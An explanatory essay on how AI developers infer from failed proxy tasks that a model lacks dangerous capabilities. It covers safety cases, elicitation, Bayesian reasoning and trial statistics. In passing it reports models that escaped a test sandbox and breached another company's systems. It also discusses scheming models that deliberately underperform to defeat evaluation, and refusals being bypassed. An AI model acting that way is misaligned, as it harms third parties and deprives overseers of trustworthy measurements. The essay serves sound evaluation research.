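# What a failed proxy task shows about dangerous AI capabilities

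## Proxy tasks and the harms they stand for

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm or help a person cause it. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests on the most advanced models, usually before release. Most concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting without human direction. Companies have tied decisions about release and safeguards to the results. They may release a low-scoring model with ordinary protections, but if a model scores high, they may filter its answers more strictly, tighten security or delay its release.

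A model's skill can be impressive without being dangerous. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno counts a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A model that explains uranium enrichment clearly does not supply centrifuges. For an attacker who has none, obtaining them is the bottleneck, meaning the step or skill whose absence stops that attacker from succeeding. A state that already has a nuclear industry faces a different bottleneck and might gain more from the same answers.

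### Why evaluators use stand-ins

The most direct test would be to have someone attempt the harm with the model's help and see how far they got. This is plainly open to ethical objection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, points out that such a study could also violate national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Its findings might be an "information hazard", meaning information that may do harm when shared. Governments also keep much of the relevant data classified. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry consortium, describes realistic simulations as so demanding that developers may be unable to run them on every model. A test can also do damage itself. According to the CSIS primer, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that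 models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised another company's systems.

Evaluators therefore use proxy tasks, which are safe to test and stand in for harmful real-world steps or attacks that nobody can test directly. For biology and chemistry, Bengio and colleagues give the examples of synthesising pharmaceuticals and culturing low-risk bacteria. In cybersecurity, the proxy is often breaking into a computer that the evaluators set up for the test.

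A proxy task has to resemble the harm closely enough to be informative but differ from it enough to be safe, and making it safer tends to make it less informative. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn that performance on proxy tasks does not always predict outcomes in real settings, especially when people and models work together.

### From threat to decision

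A score on a proxy task means little until someone states what it is evidence for. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) do this for a cyberattack in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They build a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Theirs is an inability argument, which tries to show that a hypothetical AI model cannot cause unacceptable harm even with its safeguards removed.

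The chain begins with a threat model, an explicit account of who might cause harm, by what route and with what help from AI. Here the attacker is a "technical non-expert", for instance a data analyst or engineer with little or no knowledge of security. This person has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. Goemans and colleagues deliberately start from a weak attacker. They reason that if the model cannot make even the easiest harmful attacks possible, another area of high concern is unlikely. This seems right for a model that gives little help to anyone, but less clearly so for one whose advice only a trained person could use. In the biological and chemical field, Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether AI mainly enables novices or makes people with expertise more efficient.

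The capability in this threat model is finding weaknesses in software and then exploiting them. That is too broad to test directly, so evaluators turn it into capture-the-flag exercises, a common format in security training. The organisers hide a "flag", usually a random string of characters, in a computer system, and the contestant has to use security skills to find it. A program can mark the exercise by checking whether the contestant produced the string. The template has one suite of exercises for discovering weaknesses and another for exploiting them.

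Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in seven tiers, from a novice without technical skills to a well-resourced state. They ask whether the model lifts a non-expert to the next tier, the "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. To find the threshold score for this level, evaluators would ideally run experiments in which real non-experts and apprentices attempt the exercises with only internet search to help them. The threshold would still be approximate, because study volunteers have different motives and constraints from criminals.

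The last link is the developer's decision about whether the risk is acceptable. If the results stay below the threshold, and the evaluators can show that the exercises and the testing were adequate, the developer concludes that this route to harm poses no unacceptable risk. If the results go above it, the inability argument fails and the developer needs a different one, such as that its safeguards will hold. Many developers have made what Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, calls "if-then commitments" to take some step, such as pausing training or improving security, once a model crosses a threshold. They usually choose the thresholds themselves. At OpenAI, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an internal advisory group approves the threat models behind the company's thresholds, and no third party validates them.

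The cyber example has dated quickly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes continued improvement on capture-the-flag exercises by the model, which Anthropic announced that April. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*; two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. A developer could hardly argue that a non-expert using such a model would remain below an apprentice's level. A developer making an inability argument about cyberattacks for a leading model would now need a more demanding threat model and harder exercises to match.

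### The main kinds of proxy

Question sets are the easiest proxy tasks to run. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that developers can run a batch of these automated tests within days. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for example, tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that might interest a malicious actor. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. But a model can sometimes reach the right option in a multiple-choice test by a shortcut, and a person who has the right answer may still be unable to carry out the work.

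In an agentic task, the model works through many steps, running programs and reacting to the results. Examples include capture-the-flag exercises and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a series of weaknesses that an attacker must exploit in order. These come closer to a real operation, though AISI notes that its ranges have lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off an alert. Models are improving at such tasks fast enough to make the tests too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and reports that two models released after the estimate beat that trend.

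In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and probe the model however they like. Unlike a fixed test, this lets them follow up a promising answer. But the results depend on who takes part, how many rounds they get and which tools the model has, so another team may not reproduce them. Vaccaro and colleagues add that teams tend to stop as soon as harmful text appears, before finding out whether a person could use it, and rarely compare the result with what the same person could have done with a search engine.

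Uplift studies compare what a person can do with the model to what they can do without it, and the improvement is called uplift. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), safety researchers use the word with risk in mind, while researchers on human performance use it for any measurable gain. Goemans and colleagues use a stricter test, counting uplift only when an attacker reaches a higher tier.

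Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that such a study compare at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The condition with the model alone shows whether the participants contributed anything or merely passed on its output. Their measure of uplift is a ratio,

U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it).

If 10 in 100 participants finish a task unaided and 30 in 100 finish it with the model, the ratio U is 3. If no unaided participant can finish, U is infinite, which is treated as a flag that the model has created a new ability. The ratio is easy to read but doesn't show the starting rate, since a rise from 1% to 5% and one from 10% to 50% both give U = 5.

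The choice of proxy task can change how dangerous a model appears. CSIS summarises one study in which non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial of models from mid-2025, with 153 participants, found no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage process.

Developers usually combine these methods, starting with those that need the fewest resources. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model that scores below an older model already considered safe may need no further tests. If it scores higher, developers test it on particular bottlenecks, and they simulate a whole threat when no bottleneck seems to remain. A low score on an early proxy can therefore mean that nobody runs the more realistic test.

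### What a model can do and what it would do

A model's score on an exercise can vary widely depending on how evaluators set up the test. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompting, fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), tools and computing budget. Under-elicitation is testing that draws out less than the model can do. Much of the work of elicitation goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. An affordance is anything a set-up lets the model or its user do, such as using the internet, running code or calling other models. If evaluators withhold internet access that users will have, they test a different combination of model and affordances from the one people will use.

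Capability is also separate from propensity, which is how a model tends to behave. A model may be able to help with an attack but refuse, or it may comply but give no useful help. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to examine propensities and affordances as sources of risk, in addition to capabilities.

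The inability argument concerns only capability, but developers train their released models to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal during a test is evidence about the model's propensity and leaves its capability unmeasured. Many evaluators therefore use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a "low-refusal" model. The Forum's reason is that even attackers with few resources can get past refusals with basic fine-tuning or prompts designed to defeat them.

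### Lower bounds and upper bounds

When a model solves an exercise, evaluators have a lower bound on its ability because they know it can do at least that much. An upper bound is a level that the model certainly does not exceed. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests supply lower bounds but, with current methods, cannot supply upper bounds. Their best example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type. When other researchers gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

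Let *s* be the best score that evaluators obtain on a proxy task, *c* the best score that an attacker could obtain with the same model, and *T* the threshold of concern. Assume that the attacker could do whatever the evaluators did, so that *s* ≤ *c*. If *s* reaches *T*, then *c* does too, and the developer knows that the model has reached the threshold. If *s* falls short of *T*, *c* may or may not reach it, but releasing a model on grounds of inability requires *c* < *T*.

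How far evaluators can close this gap is in dispute. Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell whether evaluators have drawn out everything a model can do. In a call for research proposals in early 2025, Open Philanthropy set the more modest goal of reliable upper bounds on performance "within available budgets". The two positions are closer on misuse by people. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators then need to consider only what human attackers could get out of the model, and that a good team can probably get more out of it than amateurs could, though perhaps not more than a state could. Such an upper bound holds only for attackers with a stated level of skill, money and access. It also applies only to the proxy task, so the developer still has to show that it carries over to the harmful one.

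## The argument from a failed proxy, step by step

A failed proxy task is informative about a harmful task only if the two are connected. The usual connection is necessity: any model able to do the harmful task would also be able to do the proxy. Let *H* stand for "the model can do the harmful task" and *P* for "the model can do the proxy task". The argument then runs:

- If *H*, then *P*.
- Not *P*.
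- Therefore, not *H*.

Logicians call this form modus tollens, and it is valid, meaning that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well. But if a model succeeds at the proxy task, we cannot deduce whether *H* is true from "if *H*, then *P*" and *P*, because many harmless models may be able to do the task too. For example, most people who write malicious software can write a short ordinary program, but so can millions of people who could not attack anything.

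Social scientists use the same pattern, which they call a hoop test, to trace the causes of an event. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, failing the test rules out an explanation, while passing supports it without proving it. Here, the hypothesis being tested is that an AI model is dangerous.

The second premise is harder to establish than it looks because tests set only lower bounds on ability, which *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls a commonplace of the field. The argument therefore bases a firm conclusion on failures, the results that reveal least about the limits of a model's ability. The premise also depends on what "can" means. On a philosophical definition reported in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A capable model might therefore fail a test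 through bad luck, or because nobody got it to try properly. And an attacker who can make many attempts may not need a reliable model.

### Necessity as the test of a proxy

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) uses the first premise to test whether a proxy is valid: success at the proxy "must be a necessary requirement for success at the dangerous ...". A proxy doesn't meet this requirement if there is an unanticipated way to cause the harm without the skill it tests. Suppose the proxy is finding a flaw in software. An attacker who gets into the same system by tricking an employee out of a password doesn't need that skill, so a model that fails the proxy might still help with the attack.

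Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could perhaps justify the claim that the tested skill is necessary for misuse by people, if they understand the possible routes as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for a model acting on its own, which might exploit a weakness in a way no human would, without needing that skill. They list three assumptions for testing an existing model: that the proxy is valid, that evaluators have considered every relevant threat, and that they have drawn out the model's full abilities. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, and to halt development where the justification is inadequate.

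The claim that a capability is necessary for some harm can be hard to defend, even when it looks obvious. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument by Google DeepMind that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the review, the company reasoned that a model would need both basic awareness of its own situation and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to do this. It then used proxy tasks to argue that Gemini lacked one or the other.

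The reviewers gave two accidents as examples of severe harm that didn't require stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and caused losses of over $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike failure clearly meets the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that severe harm requires stealth, and a saboteur who made the same change on purpose might well have got it past the same controls.

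Developers also use proxies to anticipate dangerous abilities. They test for a "precursor" ability that they expect to appear first, and treat further development as safe while the precursor is absent. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this use, including that the precursor is necessary for the dangerous ability and that it appears early enough for evaluators to catch it. In their later paper on the limits of evaluations, they add that a third factor might produce both abilities at once, in which case the test would give no warning.

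### Two fuller versions

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, had already set out a general inability argument. They compare it to saying that a diamond is safe because the would-be robber is an infant. The argument has to hold even if the developer published the system's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. A red team first lists the strategies that users or the system itself might follow. The developer then has to support five subclaims:

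1. If the system cannot do the proxy tasks, it cannot carry out the listed strategies.
2. The system cannot do the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
3. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the system's ability at those tasks.
4. The system will stay unable to do them throughout the period of deployment, even if it learns from use or someone modifies it.
5. The red team is good enough, compared with users and with the system itself, at finding harmful strategies.

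Clymer and colleagues' example proxies show how demanding the first subclaim is. For terrorists who want help with a biological weapon, the proxy is scoring above 50% on a set of related questions. A model could score 40% and still correctly answer the few questions that a particular attacker needed answered. For a system that makes money and copies itself across the internet, the proxy is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Read literally, this task is not necessary, because the system could earn money online in other ways.

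Clymer and colleagues rate arguments of this kind as practical and potentially strong, but weak in scalability, meaning that they stop working as systems become more capable. They reason that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. The fourth subclaim also limits how long a result stays valid, because a system that fails today might later train on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and work out steps it had been missing.

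The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues lays out the argument as a tree of claims, with evidence supporting the lowest-level ones. The crucial step replaces the claim that the model is poor at finding weaknesses in software with the claim that it scores below the threshold on a suite of exercises. This step is valid only if a score below the threshold means the threat in question is of no concern.

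The template again depends on a ranking of difficulty when it starts from the "easiest" threats. That ranking comes from experience with human attackers. If something that is hard for people is easy for a model, a test built around the attack that is easiest for people could miss it.

Goemans and colleagues list eight "defeaters", reasons why the evidence might not support a claim. Two of them concern attacks of a new kind, which the template leaves to monitoring after release: harm might come faster than the developer can respond, and the developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The others bear more directly on the tests:

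- Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so evaluators may not know about them.
- Under commercial pressure, evaluators may choose tasks that the model does badly on.
- A combined score may hide abilities that matter in practice.
- Attackers may not disclose the improvements they have made to a model.
- A state may have better data for fine-tuning than the evaluators have.
- A scheming model may get past attempts to draw out its abilities by fine-tuning.

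They also assume some claims of completeness without giving evidence. One is that under-elicitation has only two key sources: insufficient effort by evaluators and deliberate underperformance by the model. They suggest that uncertainty about completeness may be the central difficulty for safety cases of this kind, and recommend that later work assign probabilities to the claims.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this by having language models play a panel of experts. The panel's estimates ranged from 19%, for a scheming model defeating fine-tuning, to 73%, for attackers' private data undermining the evaluation. Ten runs gave similar figures, so the method is repeatable, but the panel could be wrong in the same way each time. Barrett and colleagues expected that further work on a real safety case would reduce or remove most of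 these problems.

### Four steps from result to conclusion

These versions divide the reasoning in different places. For a single harmful task, it can be set out as four steps:

1. *Sampling.* The model had few or no successes in the test, so its rate of success in that set-up is low.
2. *Elicitation.* Its rate of success is low with the prompts, training and computing budget that the evaluators tried, so it would be low even at the model's best.
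3. *Attacker equivalence.* The model's best performance in the evaluators' set-up is low, so a real attacker using it would do no better on the proxy.
4. *Difficulty ordering.* The attacker could not do the proxy task with the model, so the attacker could not do the harmful task with it either.

Suppose a model breaks into none of the computers in a set of exercises. The sampling step is wrong if the model would have broken into some of them with more attempts. The elicitation step is wrong if the model would have succeeded with a better scaffold. The attacker equivalence step is wrong if the model failed because it lacked a tool that criminals have, or a hint that a person working with it would have supplied. Even if those three steps are right, the difficulty ordering step is wrong if the exercises were harder than the attacker's real target.

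In the earlier notation for lower and upper bounds, sampling, elicitation and attacker equivalence together let the developer infer *c* < *T* from *s* < *T*, where *s* is the evaluators' score and *c* is the best score an attacker could get. The difficulty ordering then extends the result from the proxy task to the harmful one. This is Barnett and Thiergart's necessity requirement, with the attacker and the model considered together. Clymer and colleagues cover elicitation in their subclaims about fine-tuning, and much of attacker equivalence in their subclaims about later changes and the red team's skill. None of the three versions lists sampling as a separate step, perhaps because "the model cannot do the proxy" sounds like something evaluators observe directly.

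The four steps cover one harmful task. To conclude that a model is safe in general, the developer must repeat them for every route to harm that matters and show that the list of routes is complete. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, write that evaluators who have not tested every relevant capability need confidence that poor results on the tested ones strongly predict poor results on the rest. Balesni and colleagues warn that such transfer between related tasks is often not straightforward.

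### How the doubts add up

Each step can be plausible on its own while the argument as a whole remains shaky. Suppose that, having seen the results, an evaluator thinks each step has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. The conclusion can be false only if at least one step is wrong. By a rule called Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. So

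P(conclusion is false) ≤ 5% + 5% + 5% + 5% = 20%,

and the conclusion holds with a probability of at least 80%.

This calculation holds whether or not the steps are independent. With a 5% chance of error in each, the probability that all four hold would be 80% if no two errors occurred together, about 81.5% if the errors were independent, and 95% if they always occurred together. Some overlap is likely, since a rushed evaluation may have both too few attempts and poor prompts. But an evaluator who doesn't know how the errors are related can rely only on the 80% minimum. The probability that the model is harmless may be higher than the probability that all four steps hold, because a model may be harmless even when one of the steps is wrong.

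Barrett and colleagues applied this "sum of doubts" to a small part of the cyber template, about how quickly a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline. To be 95% confident in the whole part, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. For the four steps here, the figure is 98.75% each. The bound holds whether or not the components are independent, although Barrett and colleagues say it assumes independence. Only the alternative method they try, multiplying the probabilities together, needs that assumption.

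A low minimum doesn't always mean a bad argument. Barrett and colleagues note that a safety case that spells out more claims tends to get a lower figure than a vaguer one, although it may be more thorough. The inputs are also judgements, since nobody has measured how often the difficulty ordering fails for a typical proxy. An evaluator who writes down 5% may have little basis for preferring it to 15%, which would lower the guaranteed minimum to 40%.

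### How far a result should change the estimate

An evaluator can also start with a prior probability that the model is dangerous, meaning that the attacker in the threat model could do the harmful task with the model's help. The evaluator can then use Bayes' rule to update that probability after the test. The update depends on how often dangerous models fail the proxy compared with harmless ones.

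Imagine 1,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous, so the prior is 20%. Suppose harmless models fail the proxy 90% of the time, so 720 of the 800 fail. If dangerous models fail 5% of the time, 10 of them fail too. Of the 730 models that fail, 10 are dangerous, so a failure lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 1.4%. If dangerous models instead fail 40% of the time, 80 of the 800 models that fail are dangerous, and the probability drops only to 10%.

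The same calculation applies to passes. Suppose 95% of dangerous models pass, which makes 190 passes. If 10% of harmless models also pass, they add 80, and a pass raises the probability of danger to about 70%. If 60% of harmless models pass, they add 480, and the probability rises only to 28%. The table gives the results for four invented proxies, all with the 20% prior.

| Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Probability of danger after a failure | Probability of danger after a pass |
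|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 1.4% | 70% |
| 95% | 60% | 3% | 28% |
| 60% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The proxy that 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless models pass comes closest to the usual picture of the argument, in which a failure is reassuring and a pass is only somewhat concerning. But this asymmetry depends on the proxy. If 60% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless models pass, a pass is strong evidence of danger and a failure is weak evidence of safety.

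If dangerous and harmless models pass a proxy task equally often, the result is no evidence of whether a model is dangerous. Kaur (2026) makes the same point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* about attempts to draw harmful output from a model. Suppose a procedure succeeds against 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones. Five failed attempts with it provide less evidence of safety than one failed attempt with a procedure whose rates are 90% and 10%. A high success rate against risky models therefore does not by itself make a procedure informative.

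If a dangerous model fails the proxy task, at least one of the four steps must have gone wrong. Suppose each step goes wrong for at most 5% of dangerous models. Then at most 20% of dangerous models fail, and with the same prior and the same failure rate for harmless models as before, a model that fails has at most a 5.3% probability of being dangerous. This doesn't conflict with the earlier minimum of 80%, because the 5% in that calculation was the evaluator's remaining doubt about each step after seeing the result, not the share of dangerous models for which the step goes wrong. The calculation here also uses the prior and the failure rate of harmless models.

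No one has a large collection of models known to be dangerous on which to measure these rates. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case used Bayesian reasoning to ask whether the test results were more likely if the inability claim was true than if it was false. They chose not to publish numbers because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the pieces of evidence too closely related. They judged that the stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks tested, and only weak support to the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. This seems a sensible way to report such a result, because it separates performance on the proxy from the inference about harm.

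### When "conservative" is a fair word

A safety estimate is conservative if its errors tend to exaggerate the danger. The argument from a failed proxy is arguably conservative because the proxy is meant to be easier than the harmful task. If it is easier, evaluators will sometimes flag a harmless model as dangerous but will seldom clear a dangerous one.

This defence covers only the difficulty ordering. When a model has failed, a mistake in sampling or elicitation can only have made it look less capable than it is. The assumption of attacker equivalence can be wrong in either direction. Evaluators may have a helpful-only model and the ability to fine-tune it, which ordinary users lack, while an attacker may have better tools or more time. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the evaluators' advantage depends on the developer's security, since anyone who steals the weights can fine-tune the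 model too.

It is fair to call a proxy test conservative when there is evidence that the proxy is easier than the harmful task for the attacker in question, and when the test gives the model at least as much help as that attacker could. Clymer and colleagues also require a large safety margin. If these conditions aren't met, the test may not be conservative, even if the evaluators intended it to be.

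A developer cannot work out how often a proxy misses dangerous models from how often it flags harmless ones. Two of the proxies in the table flag 60% of harmless models, but one misses 5% of dangerous models and the other misses 40%.

The harder the proxy, the more likely a dangerous model is to fail it, so a difficult test doesn't make the argument more cautious. A developer that wants to release a model therefore has a reason to prefer hard proxies. Barrett and colleagues include this problem in a checklist for people who write safety cases. As an example of resisting confirmation bias, they describe a developer who notices that the chosen proxy is particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one.

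## A few test runs against many attempts by an attacker

In the sampling step, evaluators infer from a model's failures that it would rarely succeed in the same set-up. How low a success rate they can infer depends on how many runs they did. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, it averaged five runs on its harder capture-the-flag exercises and ten on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. An attacker who can start again after each failure may make far more attempts.

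### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model has the same unknown chance *p* of succeeding on every trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next. The chance of no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which such a run of failures would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

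For 10 trials the bound is about 26%, and for 100 it is about 3%. If the true rate were above the bound, the evaluators would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound, because that probability would also depend on the evaluators' prior. When the number of trials, *n*, is large, the bound is close to 3/*n*. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to work by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983.

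Stricter standards need far more trials. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) outlines a safety case for a model that might manipulate its developer's own staff. Its example of a sufficient result is 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Evaluators would need 4,603 trials without a success, the smallest *n* for which 0.999^*n* is no more than 0.01. If the model succeeds once, they would need about 6,600 in total. Dassanayake and colleagues also think realistic manipulation tests require human participants, so their standard would mean thousands of sessions with people for every task.

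Automated tests are cheaper. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code. In one part of the study, 16,768 attempts cost roughly $566,000, or about $34 each. At that price, 4,603 attempts at a single task would cost around $155,000. A large developer could afford this for a few important tasks, though probably not for hundreds.

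### The same model seen by a tester and an attacker

If a model's true success rate is 1%, evaluators who run ten independent tests will see no successes with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. An attacker who makes 300 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

A test with no successes gives little assurance against an attacker who can try many times. If the model's success rate is exactly at the 95% bound after *n* failures, an attacker who makes *k* attempts has a 1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*) chance of at least one success. This chance depends only on the ratio of *k* to *n*. When the attacker makes as many attempts as the evaluators did, it could be as high as 95%. To keep it below 5%, the evaluators need about 58 failed trials for every attempt they expect from the attacker.

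| Test runs, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate (95% confidence) | Chance of success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 4,603 | 0.07% | 6% |

The last column is the worst case that the test can't rule out, and the true rate may be much lower or zero. But rates near 1% occur. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes running OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on part of the Linux operating system that contained a known security flaw. The model found the flaw in 8 runs. When Heelan gave it about four times as much code to read, it found the flaw only once in 100 runs, though it also reported a similar flaw that Heelan hadn't known about. A ten-run test would have missed the known flaw about 43% of the time at the 8% rate and 90% of the time at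 the 1% rate.

Two older models did worse on the smaller body of code. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. The upper bound on Sonnet 3.5's true success rate is about 3%, the same as the rate observed for Sonnet 3.7, so even 100 runs each are too few to show that the two models differ.

### A formal test for absence

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this reasoning into a statistical test. Evaluators choose a safety threshold *p*₀, run *n* independent trials and count *k* successes. The test is one-sided because evaluators use it only to check whether the model's success rate is below the threshold. In the usual form of such a test, they presume that the rate is at least *p*₀ and reject this only if *k* or fewer successes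 would be very unlikely if the rate were *p*₀. The burden of proof is therefore on anyone claiming that the capability is absent.

With a threshold of 1% and a 5% limit on false claims of absence, 299 trials without a success are enough, but ten trials can never be. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive the test's power, or its chance of clearing a model that is below the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% would get through 299 trials without a success about 74% of the time, but a model with a rate of 0.5% would do so only 22% of the time. To clear such models reliably, evaluators have to run more trials and allow for a few successes.

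Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two refinements. One is a sequential test, in which evaluators assess the evidence after each trial and stop once it is strong enough in either direction. When the capability is absent, this gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average. Evaluators have to fix the stopping rule in advance, because adding trials until an ordinary test gives the answer they want raises the error rate above that test's stated limit.

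The other refinement is for developers who claim that several capabilities are absent at once, since each claim is another chance to be wrong. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the claims. With ten capabilities and an overall limit of 5%, each claim may have only a 0.5% chance of error, and testing against the 1% threshold then takes 528 trials per capability instead of 299. There is also a less strict version based on the Simes procedure.

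Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power to support their negative findings at the thresholds their policy claims implied. A developer with such a result can report that the model did not succeed, but it can't yet claim that the model's success rate is below the threshold, even if the prompts were good and the task was relevant.

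### Attempts that fail together

The figures so far assume independent trials with a fixed success rate. But an attacker who lacks one essential skill may fail the 300th attempt for the same reason as the first.

Researchers measure the benefit of repetition with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If *c* of *n* runs at a task succeed, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

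where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. In other words, it is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain a success. After ten failures the estimate is zero for every *k* up to ten. For larger *k* it is undefined, so it gives no figure at all for an attacker who makes 300 attempts.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that a fixed number of runs per task cannot, in general, determine pass@k for larger *k*, however many tasks there are. Suppose a model tries 10,000 tasks once each and succeeds on 100. It may have a 1% chance on every task, or it may always solve the same 100 tasks and never the others. With 300 attempts per task, it would solve about 95% of the tasks in the first case and still only 1% in the second.

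Real models fall between these extremes. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports tests of a relatively small open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on capture-the-flag exercises, with up to 12 attempts at each. More attempts raised its success rate significantly, but each further attempt added less than the one before.

Results from three 2026 benchmarks can be roughly compared with what we would expect if attempts were independent and every task were equally hard. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) covers simulated attacks on networks, *CWE-bench* (2026) covers defensive security work, and Spence and colleagues' benchmark covers reverse engineering.

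| Benchmark and model | One attempt | At least one success | Prediction if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentCyberRange*, GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 43.9% of tasks in 3 attempts | 68% |
| *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% of tasks in 4 attempts | 99% |
| Spence and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% of tasks in 4 attempts | over 99.9% |

Repeated attempts helped on all three benchmarks, but on the first two they helped much less than the simple formula predicts. Apparently the model, as tested, could not solve some tasks or could solve them only rarely. Lack of skill may not be the only reason. *CWE-bench* counts an attempt as failed if a safety filter blocks it, and a filter that blocks a task once may well block it every time.

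*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that if attempts are correlated but otherwise interchangeable, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is always below 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*, where *s* is the average success rate. An attacker who repeats the same kind of attempt at an average success rate of 1% therefore has at most about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. When many of the tasks are very hard for the model, each further halving of the share of unsolved tasks may take as many attempts as have already been made.

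An attacker can make the attempts less correlated by varying them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers, when searching for software flaws, told each copy of the model to focus on a different file so that the copies would be less likely to find the same bug hundreds of times.

Correlation also weakens the evaluators' evidence. Kaur gives a common correction, in which *m* related trials with correlation *ρ* count as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If 100 runs form ten groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they count as about 53 independent runs. As a first approximation, the upper bound after 100 failures is 5.5% instead of 3%.

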